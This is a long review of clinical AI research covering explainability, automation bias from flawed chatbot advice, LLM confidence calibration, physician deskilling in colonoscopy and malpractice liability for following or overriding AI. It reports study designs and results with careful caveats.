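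Simple models aren't always less accurate than complex ones on data in tables. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues, 2025) compared models that predicted heart attacks in 10,000 artificial patient records. A logistic regression had a c-statistic of 0.90, which was higher than a neural network's 0.80 but lower than the 0.96 of a random forest, which is also hard to interpret. The usual objection to simple models, that they are less accurate, is stronger for images, because nobody can write a short list of rules for pixels.

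A more serious difficulty is that people can understand a model's formula and still miss its errors. Epic said that customers could see the formula of its first sepsis model, but the model still performed poorly in Michigan. Rudin's side can fairly reply that anyone who read the formula could see that antibiotic orders were among the inputs and ask whether the model was learning from doctors' own suspicions. Seeing the formula helps whoever inspects the model before a hospital uses it much more than it helps a nurse reading a score during a shift.

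Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma (2021) defend reliance on opaque software by appealing to reliabilism, the epistemological theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. On their view, a doctor may rely on an AI she doesn't understand if there is good evidence that it is reliable, such as technical checks, tests on patients and a record of successful use. But it is hard to decide which process has to be reliable. A skin cancer detector may be reliable for patients in general but close to guessing for those with the darkest skin. Defenders can define the process more narrowly, as the use of this software on one kind of patient in one clinic, but narrower definitions leave fewer test cases, which makes the software's reliability harder to measure precisely.

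Current evidence suggests that test results are a better reason than an explanation for relying on a particular output. Explanations may still matter in persuading clinicians to use a good tool at all. Hildt describes a Copenhagen trial in which software listened to emergency calls and warned dispatchers of cardiac arrests. The software was more sensitive than the dispatchers, but they did not recognize significantly more arrests with its help. They apparently tended to disregard its warnings, which came without reasons. Better explanations might have changed that, as might better training or fewer false alarms, but no study has investigated why the dispatchers responded as they did. *Explainable medical imaging AI needs human-centered design* (Chen, Gomez and colleagues, 2022) treats transparency as a relationship between an algorithm and its users, so developers have to test explanations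 on the people who will use them. Such testing is rare. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* reviewed 20 studies and found none that checked whether clinicians understood the explanations.

### Telling clinicians what the model learned from

An explanation of one decision is different from information about the model as a whole. A developer can disclose who was in the training data, how well the model performed on different groups and where it is known to fail, without explaining any single output. *From Algorithm to Bedside* lists seven questions that clinicians should ask before trusting a tool. One is whether the developers studied patients like the clinician's own, which a heat map cannot show.

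A clinician can also use disclosed accuracy figures to decide how far to change her mind. Suppose an AI for pneumonia has a sensitivity and specificity of 90% overall, but its specificity is only 60% in patients over 80. A doctor thinks that an 85-year-old has a 20% chance of pneumonia, and the AI flags the X-ray. Using the overall figures, she would multiply her odds by 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 and arrive at 69%. Using the figures for patients over 80, she would multiply them by 0.9 / 0.4 = 2.25 and arrive at 36%, even though the heat map would look the same in both cases.

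Some evidence suggests that performance figures work as well as explanations. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, 121 participants received an AI's advice with either its performance figures, the features behind its prediction, or example cases. Average sensitivity was between 0.60 and 0.62 in all three groups, compared with 0.10 when participants used a standard clinical scoring rule. Each group had only about 40 people, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. Similar average sensitivity also doesn't show that any of the three helped people reject wrong advice.

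A busy clinician may never open the disclosure document, and group figures are a poor guide to an unusual patient. Disclosure also works only for failures that someone has already found. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* proposes that developers combine disclosure with explanation by giving the evidence for an output along with its uncertainty and the tool's relevant limitations. It recommends trials that compare predictions shown alone, with an explanation, and with both an explanation and the prediction's uncertainty. To test disclosure directly, researchers could repeat Jabbour's experiment and replace the heat map with one sentence warning that the model overdiagnoses pneumonia in patients over 80.

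## Physicians given wrong advice by a chatbot

A pneumonia detector does only one job, so its developer can warn doctors about its known weaknesses. General chatbots such as ChatGPT answer questions about any disease, so a doctor rarely has accuracy figures that fit the patient's case. These chatbots also give fluent reasons for their answers, like the written rationales that misled lay people about moles.

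### Errors in three of six cases

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients, and could consult advice from ChatGPT (the GPT-4o model) as well as conventional resources. Half the physicians got the advice unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into the advice on three cases.

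For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, chose the most likely one, and proposed up to three next steps. According to the trial's registry entry, *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), each plausible diagnosis earned one point. Supporting findings, opposing findings, the final choice and the next steps earned one point if partly right and two if completely right, so the final choice made up only about a tenth of the score. Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which advice the participants had seen.

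| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| First-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages include the three cases in which both groups had access to sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the group with flawed advice scored about 62% on the other three, a loss of 23 points. The loss among those who read the advice may have been larger because, according to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

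The trial was small, and a chatbot that made serious errors in half of all cases would be far worse than current ones. The physicians also couldn't examine the patient or order a test that might have contradicted the advice. The researchers offered ChatGPT's advice to both groups, so the trial can't show whether access to flawed advice is worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI recommendations made participants less accurate than they were without AI.

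### The same mistake from a colleague

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information harms diagnostic reasoning whatever its source. A mistaken referral letter can mislead a doctor too. Both groups in the trial could consult advice from ChatGPT, so the difference between them shows the harm done by wrong advice, but not how much of that harm arose because doctors deferred to a machine.

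To separate automation bias from the effect of bad information, researchers would need to give some physicians the same advice but tell them that a colleague wrote it. Suppose physicians score 85 with right advice under either label, but with wrong advice they score 70 when they think a colleague wrote it and 60 when they think ChatGPT did. Bad information would then explain 15 points of the 25-point drop in the ChatGPT group, and automation bias would explain the other 10. If physicians given wrong advice scored 60 under both labels, the results would show no sign of automation bias.

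In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues gave 138 radiologists and 127 physicians trained in internal or emergency medicine eight chest X-rays each, with advice on every one. Human experts had prepared all the advice, which was wrong for two of the eight X-rays. Some participants believed the advice came from an AI, and others believed it came from an experienced radiologist.

Wrong advice greatly reduced accuracy among both the radiologists and the other physicians. When the advice was wrong, 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians misdiagnosed both X-rays, though some might have done so anyway. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought an AI had produced it, but the label did not significantly affect accuracy in either group.

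The result supports the objection, but each physician saw only two pieces of wrong advice, so the study could have missed a moderate effect of the label. The study also didn't test a chatbot's writing style. *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that directly tested whether fluent, assured text makes automation bias more likely.

The right remedy depends on why wrong advice misleads doctors. If they defer specifically to machines, teaching them about AI's weaknesses should help. The 20 hours of training did not prevent the harm in Pakistan, but without an untrained group for comparison, it is unknown whether the training reduced it. If doctors can be misled by wrong suggestions from any source, they need to look for evidence against a suggestion whether it comes from a person or a machine.

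### A traffic light beside the advice

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to tell physicians when to be suspicious of a chatbot's advice. Seventy-two physicians with AI training diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice again contained serious errors in three of the cases. One group saw only the advice, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, for each case, a numerical rating with a red, orange or green light.

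According to the trial's registry entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the software set the color of the light by averaging confidence ratings for the recommendation from three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 itself). The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only if all three ratings were 100%.

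Physicians who saw both the colors and the accuracy figure scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a 95% interval of 1.4 to 13.9. Because they saw the two cues together, the trial can't show which one made the difference. The higher overall score also can't show whether they rejected more errors or just reasoned more carefully about every case.

The confidence signal may also be less reliable in a hospital than it was in the study, because the researchers had inserted the errors and the three models were checking mistakes that GPT-5.1 had not made itself. When a chatbot makes its own mistake, it may be just as confident when it checks the answer, and other models trained on similar text may make the same mistake.

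Suppose ChatGPT is right in 90 of 100 cases. A good signal might show red for 8 of the 10 wrong answers and 9 of the 90 right ones. Nearly half the red answers would be wrong, compared with 2 of the other 83. A useless signal might show red for 2 of the wrong answers and 18 of the right ones, so a tenth of the answers would be wrong whatever the color. A physician who trusted it would waste time checking 18 right answers and be less careful with 8 wrong ones, which could be worse than having no signal.

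Some models would be a poor source for such a signal. *HalluCXR* (2026) tested several on interpreting chest X-rays and asked for their confidence. Qwen2-VL's stated confidence was 100% in 89% of its responses, and about three quarters of those contained false or invented statements. For GPT-5.1, one of the models used for the traffic light, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 41 percentage points. The trial used written cases, so the gap there may have been much smaller.

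### What a chatbot means by 90%

A conventional risk model calculates probabilities with an equation fitted to patients' outcomes. When a chatbot is asked how sure it is, it generates a number the way it generates the rest of its text, by predicting likely next words. This doesn't ensure that the answers it labels "90%" are right 90% of the time. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (2025) reports that models usually state a confidence between 80 and 100, often in multiples of 5, perhaps imitating how people express confidence.

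Software can also estimate a chatbot's confidence from the probability that the model assigned to each word, but this depends on wording as well as diagnosis. The model may split probability between "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", although they mean the same thing. According to *Just how sure are you?* (2026), these probabilities also become less reliable after developers train a model on human feedback to refine its answers. Another method asks the same question several times and counts how often the answer recurs, but a model can repeat a mistake every time. In *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*, Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026) compared 27 methods while gradually revealing each patient's information, and found that methods that worked on one set of cases could do badly on another. Their own method looks up the typical symptoms of the proposed disease and checks which ones the patient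 has, lacks or hasn't mentioned. It separated right diagnoses from wrong ones better than the existing methods.

Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, asked six models 2,000 multiple-choice medical questions each. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | Correct answers | Average gap between stated confidence and accuracy |
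|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 6.3 points |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 9.4 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 6.0 points |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 12.7 points |

GPT-4o, which was used in the first Pakistani trial, had the largest gap of the six models. The average gap also varied by subject, from 4 points for skin disease to 14 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident.

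A model's confidence ratings can be useless even when they are fairly close to its accuracy, because a model that gives every answer the same confidence may be right about that often. *Performance of the Large Language Models* found that, on a Chinese nursing exam, GPT-4o rated its confidence at 8 or more out of 10 for 165 of its 166 right answers and 67 of its 71 wrong ones. It was right 70% of the time overall and 71% of the time when it was highly confident, so a high rating was almost no help in judging whether an answer was right.

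*Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) found that three models' confidence in their leading diagnosis hardly varied between cases that dermatologists found easy and hard. When a model gave a diagnosis its top rating, at least one of three dermatologists had listed the same diagnosis 47% to 67% of the time, depending on the model.

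Confidence should also fall when information is missing. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) removed the right answer from 500 multiple-choice questions and added the option "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". Some models kept choosing one of the remaining diagnoses with high confidence, though all of them were wrong. The test only partly imitates a consultation, because the questions still included all the patient's details and lacked only the right answer.

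Chatbots aren't always overconfident. In the same study, GPT-5 was slightly underconfident on the ordinary questions. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) describes a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, that was right 93.5% of the time with an average confidence of 78.4%, and was usually more confident when it was right. Outside medicine, *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found two models better calibrated than its human tester, but newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. A hospital that wants to use a chatbot's stated confidence therefore has to test how well it matches accuracy for the particular model and kind of case.

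### Rare diseases in a vast training set

Chatbots learn from far more text than any doctor could read, but little of it may concern a particular rare disease. They can therefore have too few similar cases to learn from, the same problem that made some of the heart-attack predictions unstable. *Can We Edit LLMs for Long-Tail Biomedical Knowledge?* (2025) cites research on general knowledge in which models answered questions more accurately when the subject appeared more often in their training text. In medicine, *Fact or Guesswork?* (2025) found that errors were concentrated in categories with many terms that seldom appear in PubMed, a database of medical literature.

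*MIMIC-RD* (2026), which tested models on cases drawn from real clinical notes, reports that rare diseases together affect about one in ten Americans. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models with publicly available weights missed about 60% of the rare diseases even when the prompt included the relevant findings. Scarce training data is a likely cause, but rare diseases can also resemble common ones and are hard for doctors too. The strongest commercial models may do better. Doctors have particular reason to want a second opinion on an unusual case, but if a chatbot states 90% confidence about almost everything, they can't tell from that figure that it was trained on few descriptions of the disease.

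### Chatbots that outscored physicians

Relying too little on a chatbot can also harm patients, and there is growing evidence that models can diagnose written cases better than many doctors. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) provided some early evidence. Fifty American physicians diagnosed up to six cases in an hour, with or without GPT-4, and were scored in much the same way as in the Pakistani trials. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% with conventional resources, a difference that could have been due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

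The researchers had refined their instructions to GPT-4, while more than half the physicians had used such a chatbot less than once a month or never. GPT-4's lead over the physicians without it was also uncertain, with an interval of 2 to 30 points, because the estimate came from three runs through six cases. Later randomized trials have found more benefit. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a modest improvement in one of these trials, and suggests that gains may be larger when physicians receive AI training or use the software as part of a collaborative process.

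*Superhuman performance of a large language model* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) compared OpenAI's o1 with two physicians on 79 real emergency cases in Boston. The table shows how often each gave the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| First assessment by an emergency physician | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
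| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

The two doctors who graded the answers could rarely tell which came from the AI. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that *Science* published the study in April 2026. Much newer models than o1 were available by then.

The comparison favored o1 in some respects. The physicians, who would normally see and question the patient, had only the text of the medical record, as o1 did. According to Fortune (2026), they were internists, not emergency specialists. At triage, o1 led the better physician by nine cases. The model's advantage also varied across the study's other experiments. An earlier version, o1-preview, scored 86% on five cases about how to manage patients, compared with 34% for physicians using conventional resources. But it estimated the probability of disease about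 as well as the older GPT-4 and was clearly better on only one test.

Other comparisons have had similar results under different conditions. Physicians Practice (2026) describes a Microsoft system that solved about four times as many of 56 complex cases as physicians who could not consult colleagues, textbooks or the internet. The same article reports that an AI at Cedars-Sinai gave optimal treatment recommendations for 77.1% of 461 real patients, compared with 67.1% for physicians. The second result is more relevant to ordinary care, because doctors rarely have to work without any references.

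*Diagnosing Before the Answer* (2026) tested models and four emergency physicians in China on 307 real cases of chest pain. Four models beat the physicians on one measure of diagnosis, and the physicians' approach cost the most. But when models failed, they tended to rely on a single test value. In the heart attacks they missed, they typically looked at one measurement of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, when three were available. Doctors would check whether the level was rising, so they have a specific reason to check how a chatbot used repeated tests.

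An August 2026 essay in JAMA argues, according to Medical Economics, that when AI alone is consistently better than physicians alone, it is also better than the two together, so human review could make care worse. Rodman, who worked on the o1 study and objected to the Pakistani trial, is more cautious. In Narang (2026), *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, he says the most obvious use of AI is to check doctors' work and warn them when they may be going wrong, and that good diagnostic performance doesn't prove that deploying a model would improve care.

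Whether review helps depends on which answers the physician changes. Suppose a chatbot is right in 80 of 100 cases, and a physician who reviews them all corrects 6 of the 20 errors but replaces 10 right answers with wrong ones. That leaves 76 right. If a reliable confidence signal instead selected 18 cases for review, 10 of them errors, then at the same rates she would correct 3 answers and spoil 1, leaving 82 right. If the signal were unrelated to accuracy, the 18 cases would contain only 3 or 4 errors, and she would probably spoil slightly more answers than she corrected.

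## Colonoscopists working without AI after getting used to it

A physician who reviews a chatbot's answers can correct its errors only if she can still reach the diagnosis herself. If years of working with AI weaken that ability, she will catch fewer of the software's errors, and people may not notice the decline while the software is running. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a survey in which 77% of US physicians worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI.

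Researchers have to measure the same doctors working without AI, before and after they get used to it, to find out whether they lose their skills. The mammography experiments on automation bias can't show this, because they tested readers while the AI's marks were on the screen. Several colonoscopy studies have made this before-and-after comparison.

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible camera through the large bowel and inspects the lining while withdrawing the camera. She looks for polyps, especially precancerous ones called adenomas, and removes them. Detection software analyzes the live video and draws a box around anything that resembles a polyp, but it can't mark a polyp that never appears on camera.

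### What the detection rate measures

The usual measure of a colonoscopist's quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which she finds at least one adenoma. Counting the cancers that patients later develop would be more direct but takes years. Patients of doctors with high detection rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer afterwards or die of it, probably because the rate reflects how thoroughly a doctor inspects the bowel. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) gives the recommended minimum as 25% and cites evidence that the risk of later cancer drops significantly at 35% or more.

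The adenoma detection rate is a crude measure because a colonoscopy that finds one tiny adenoma counts as much as one that finds five large ones. The rate also depends on the patients as well as the doctor, since men and older people have more adenomas. According to NICE, which issues guidance for England's health service, polyps under 5 mm are less likely to be cancerous. Software that mainly helps doctors find tiny polyps could therefore raise the rate without preventing many cancers.

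### The drop in Poland

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centers that introduced detection software in late 2021 as part of a trial. Doctors there then worked with the software on some days and without it on others. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with 648 from AI-free days in the three months after.

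The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience.

On days with AI, the detection rate was 25.3%. A trial that compared only days with and without AI after its introduction would have shown a gain of 2.9 points, although the doctors had done at least as well before they had AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI in this way. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers this hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial's comparison group had been using AI themselves. She cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomized trials, in which detection averaged 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without.

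### Other explanations for the drop

The patients in the later period included more men (45%, up from 38%), which should have raised the detection rate, but they were also younger (median age 59, down from 62), which should have lowered it. Doctors found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over and in 15% of younger ones. A five-point fall in the share of older patients would by itself lower the detection rate by about one point.

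Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for sex, age group and alarm symptoms such as weight loss. The odds of finding an adenoma after AI was introduced were 31% lower with the adjustment and 30% lower without it, so differences in these factors don't explain the drop. But the adjustment could account only for recorded information, and the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 37% of patients.

Workload is harder to dismiss as an explanation. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, because Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening program on January 1, 2022, and the centers used the freed capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that fatigue or lack of time could have lowered the detection rate. A hurried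 doctor would probably withdraw the camera faster, but the study has no data on withdrawal times. Statistical adjustment can't readily separate the effects of the software and the workload, since both changed within a few weeks. A comparison with centers that became busier without getting AI might have separated them.

Doctors could also have steered patients who were likely to have polyps toward the AI days. This would have been difficult because the date determined whether the software was on, though Zhou notes that it is unclear from the paper whether all the later AI-free patients were randomized. But steering can't explain the whole drop. The detection rate across all 1,382 later colonoscopies, with and without AI, was 24.0%, and moving patients between days would not change that figure.

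Detection was lower than expected even on days with AI. In an earlier trial, the same software raised detection by about 20%, which would have taken these doctors from 28.4% to about 34%, but they reached only 25.3%. If they had only got used to waiting for the software's boxes, detection should have fallen mainly on days without them. Different patients, a heavier workload or a general decline in attention would lower it on both kinds of day. This argument is weaker if the software raises detection little in ordinary practice, as many nonrandomized studies have found.

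The drop was also concentrated among the five female doctors, who performed about a quarter of the AI-free colonoscopies but accounted for about two thirds of the decline. Their detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 men's rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop that could have been chance. There is no obvious reason why AI would affect women more, and with only five of them, a few individuals could have produced the difference. Budzyń and colleagues also accept that the centers with the highest initial rates may have fallen furthest partly because those rates were high by chance.

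#### Less effort or less ability

Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may have kept their skill and used it less. Osmani doubts that someone with 27 years' experience could lose that skill in three months. In an interview published in The Hospitalist, Budzyń and Romańczyk said the results point to "a genuine change in behavior". Their paper cites an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was on.

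Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call such a change "skill reallocation" in their letter *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. When a tool reliably does part of a job, people practice that part less and turn to other parts, such as exposing more of the bowel lining. That could be sensible as long as the tool is working. If doctors are only paying less attention, a reminder might restore it, but if they have lost ability, they would need retraining.

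The doctors may have missed mostly small growths. They found 0.062 advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) per colonoscopy before they started using AI and 0.063 after. But the 95% interval for the difference is −0.03 to 0.03, so the data are also consistent with detection of advanced adenomas having fallen by about half.

### No decline in Japan

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) reports no such decline at a Japanese hospital that had installed detection software in half its examination rooms. The study covered 53 doctors over three years, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 examined without it by age, sex, reason for the colonoscopy and bowel preparation. *Impact of Computer-Aided Detection on Endoscopists' Learning Curve for Adenoma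 Detection* (Misawa, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), a conference abstract on the same study, gives detection rates of 40.5% with AI and 32.4% without.

The team used a CUSUM chart to look for changes in unaided skill across the colonoscopies done without AI. Hospitals can use the same kind of chart to detect drift in a model. Doctors whose detection rate had been at least 25% before the software was introduced improved over time, while the others neither improved nor declined.

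Doctors can improve over three years for many reasons, however, and ordinary learning could have hidden a loss caused by AI. The study had no group of doctors who never used the software. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial that welcomes the findings, points out that the team included developers of the software and that no beginners took part. (The editorial also says that the Polish decline was greatest among less experienced doctors, which is wrong, since all 19 were experienced.)

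The study also led to a dispute about larger growths. Henry and East (2026) noted in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* that doctors had found more invasive cancers without AI than with it, and suggested that the software draws attention to trivial polyps and away from dangerous ones. In their *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese researchers say that the numbers were small (31 cancers without AI and 16 with it) and that the cancers averaged about 2 cm across, so doctors would hardly need software to see them. They think the patients more likely differed in some way that the matching did not account for.

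That is a reasonable defense of the software, but it weakens the study's main finding. If unrecorded differences between patients can produce such a gap in cancers, a gradual change in the patients could also have hidden a decline in the doctors' skill.

### Taking the software away in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 13 Norwegian doctors worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a measure that needs no laboratory result.

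Among the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after it was removed. Among the seven less experienced doctors, it was 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. AI clearly helped them while it was on, but neither group's unaided rate changed significantly.

| | Poland | Japan | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Four centers, about six months | One hospital, three years | Three clinics, three and a half years |
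| Doctors | 19, each with over 2,000 colonoscopies | 53, no beginners | 6 with over 1,000 colonoscopies, 7 with 100 to 1,000 |
| Colonoscopies without AI | 1,443 | 2,356 | 3,274 |
| AI use during the later unaided work | On other days | In other rooms | None |
| Unaided detection | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | No decline | 29.7% before, 30.0% after (polyps of 5 mm or more) |

The Norwegian trial could have missed a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the data are compatible with any rate from about 23% to 31% after AI. The less experienced doctors had about 17 more months of practice by the final phase, which might have offset a loss, and three of them performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that phase. The trial also did not count polyps under 5 mm, which may be the ones the Polish doctors missed.

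Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI on other days, and that the effect disappears some time after the software is gone. This would fit a change of habit better than a loss of ability. It doesn't explain the Japanese result, though, because those doctors also alternated between working with and without AI. (The three teams are not rival camps. Yuichi Mori is an author of the Polish and Norwegian studies and of the Japanese team's conference abstract.)

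Learning with AI may affect doctors differently from adopting it late in a career. Orzeszko and colleagues compared three doctors who had trained with detection software to three who had trained without it, using each doctor's first 1,000 unaided colonoscopies after training. The AI-trained doctors had a detection rate of 35.5%, compared with 30.3% for the others, and also spent longer inspecting the bowel. The result is less precise than it looks with 6,000 patients, because one especially careful doctor among three could account for much of the difference. The doctors were also not randomly assigned to their training.

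### Practice without AI

The most common proposal is to have doctors work regularly with the software off. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend doing this in routine work or simulation, and auditing performance separately with and without AI. Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, in another letter about the Polish study, call for AI-free sessions and structured assessments for trainees. The gastroenterologist Shazia Siddique suggests in UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy* that the best performers may need such practice too. *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, European guidance by Mori, Kopylov and colleagues (2025), calls for basic competence in standard procedures and continuous monitoring of performance. *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) reports that hospitals are already adding safeguards to preserve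 physicians' skills.

No trial has shown that any of these proposals preserves unaided skill. The Polish study offers some evidence that the simplest one, switching AI off now and then, is not enough. Its doctors did 47% of their later colonoscopies without AI, probably far more than any practice scheme would require, and their detection rate still fell, though AI may not have been the cause. Practice might work better if doctors learned what they had missed, for example by searching recorded colonoscopies for polyps that had already been identified. Using recordings would also avoid withholding useful software from patients.

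Separate audits are sensible but slow. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, an auditor would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies from before the software was introduced and another 820 from after. A department can collect that many, but a single doctor may need years to perform them.

Some health leaders question whether doctors must keep every skill. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he says, they could handle many of those complications without opening it. The comparison with AI is fair where the new technology can also be used to fix its own failures, but it is less reassuring if hospitals rely on doctors to notice polyps that the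 software misses, or to work without it during a cyberattack.

### A trial that could settle the question

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomized crossover trials, in which each doctor works for one period with AI and one without it, in random order. But a lasting loss of skill would carry over into the AI-free period of any doctor who started with AI.

A more reliable design would randomly assign many centers to receive the software either immediately or a year later. Researchers would measure every doctor's detection rate without the software at the start, and again just before the second group received it. Changes in season, workload or screening policy would tend to affect both groups alike. The trial would need many doctors as well as many patients, because a few doctors can dominate the result. It should also record how long doctors take to withdraw the colonoscope.

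The researchers could also test both groups on recorded colonoscopies containing known polyps, to separate ability from effort. If doctors in the AI group did as well as before on the recordings but found fewer adenomas in patients, they would still have the skill but be using it less. Removing the software at the end would show whether their detection recovered.

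## Legal blame for following or overriding AI

A doctor who can still diagnose without AI may see that the software is probably wrong and still hesitate to overrule it, because the patient could sue her if she is wrong. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey of breast imaging specialists in which over 52% named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. Among colonoscopy providers, about 38% worried about who would be accountable for an AI's misdiagnosis, according to pooled surveys in *Provider Attitudes and Perceptions on Using Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. That average is rough, since the surveys ranged from 12% to 85%.

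### What a patient has to prove

A patient who sues for malpractice generally has to prove that the doctor owed her a duty of care, breached it, and injured her as a result. A doctor breaches this duty by falling below the standard of care. A bad outcome alone isn't a breach, because careful doctors also miss tumors. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) explains that American courts traditionally defined the standard of care by custom, meaning the skill and knowledge that other physicians normally have. Some courts now ask what a reasonable physician would have done.

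The software's advice can affect that judgment in four situations.

| | Doctor follows the AI | Doctor overrides the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | The decision usually does no harm, so there is nothing to sue over | The patient may come to harm, and the software had the right answer |
| **AI is wrong** | The patient may come to harm, but the doctor can point to the advice | The patient avoids harm, and nobody sues |

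A doctor who correctly overrides the AI gets no legal credit for it, but if she overrides it wrongly, the evidence may be easy to find, because some hospitals permanently store the AI's findings with the images. Her legal risk therefore depends largely on whether jurors judge overriding correct advice more harshly than following wrong advice.

### Radiologists who missed what the AI found

Mock jurors are harsher on a radiologist who misses something the AI found, Bettelheim (2026) reports in the Axios article *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*. The finding comes from an experiment that Michael Bernstein and colleagues published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. They recruited 1,334 American adults and told them about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer on a scan. The patient with the bleed suffered brain damage, and the patient with cancer died.

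Participants answered one question, whether the radiologist had met the duty of care to the patient. A "no" counted as siding with the plaintiff, the patient or family who sued. The researchers varied what each group of roughly 130 people learned about the AI. The table shows how often each group sided with the plaintiff, using figures from Cheng and Shroff (2025), *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence (AI)*.

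| What participants learned | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist worked without AI | 56.3% | about 64% |
| The AI also missed it | 50.0% | about 64% |
| The AI also missed it, and 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

Disagreeing with an AI that was right clearly hurt the radiologist. Agreeing with an AI that was wrong did not clearly help, because the small differences between the first two rows could be chance. (The exact lung cancer figures for those rows are 63.5% and 65.2%, but Cheng and Shroff are inconsistent about which is which.)

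Learning the AI's error rates changed some participants' verdicts. In the brain bleed case, the share siding with the plaintiff fell from 50% to 34% when participants learned that only 1% of the AI's negative results were wrong. The drop in the lung cancer case was smaller and could have been due to chance. Another group read that the AI had found the abnormality but that half of its positive results were false. Cheng and Shroff report that this kind of information also made participants less likely to side with the plaintiff.

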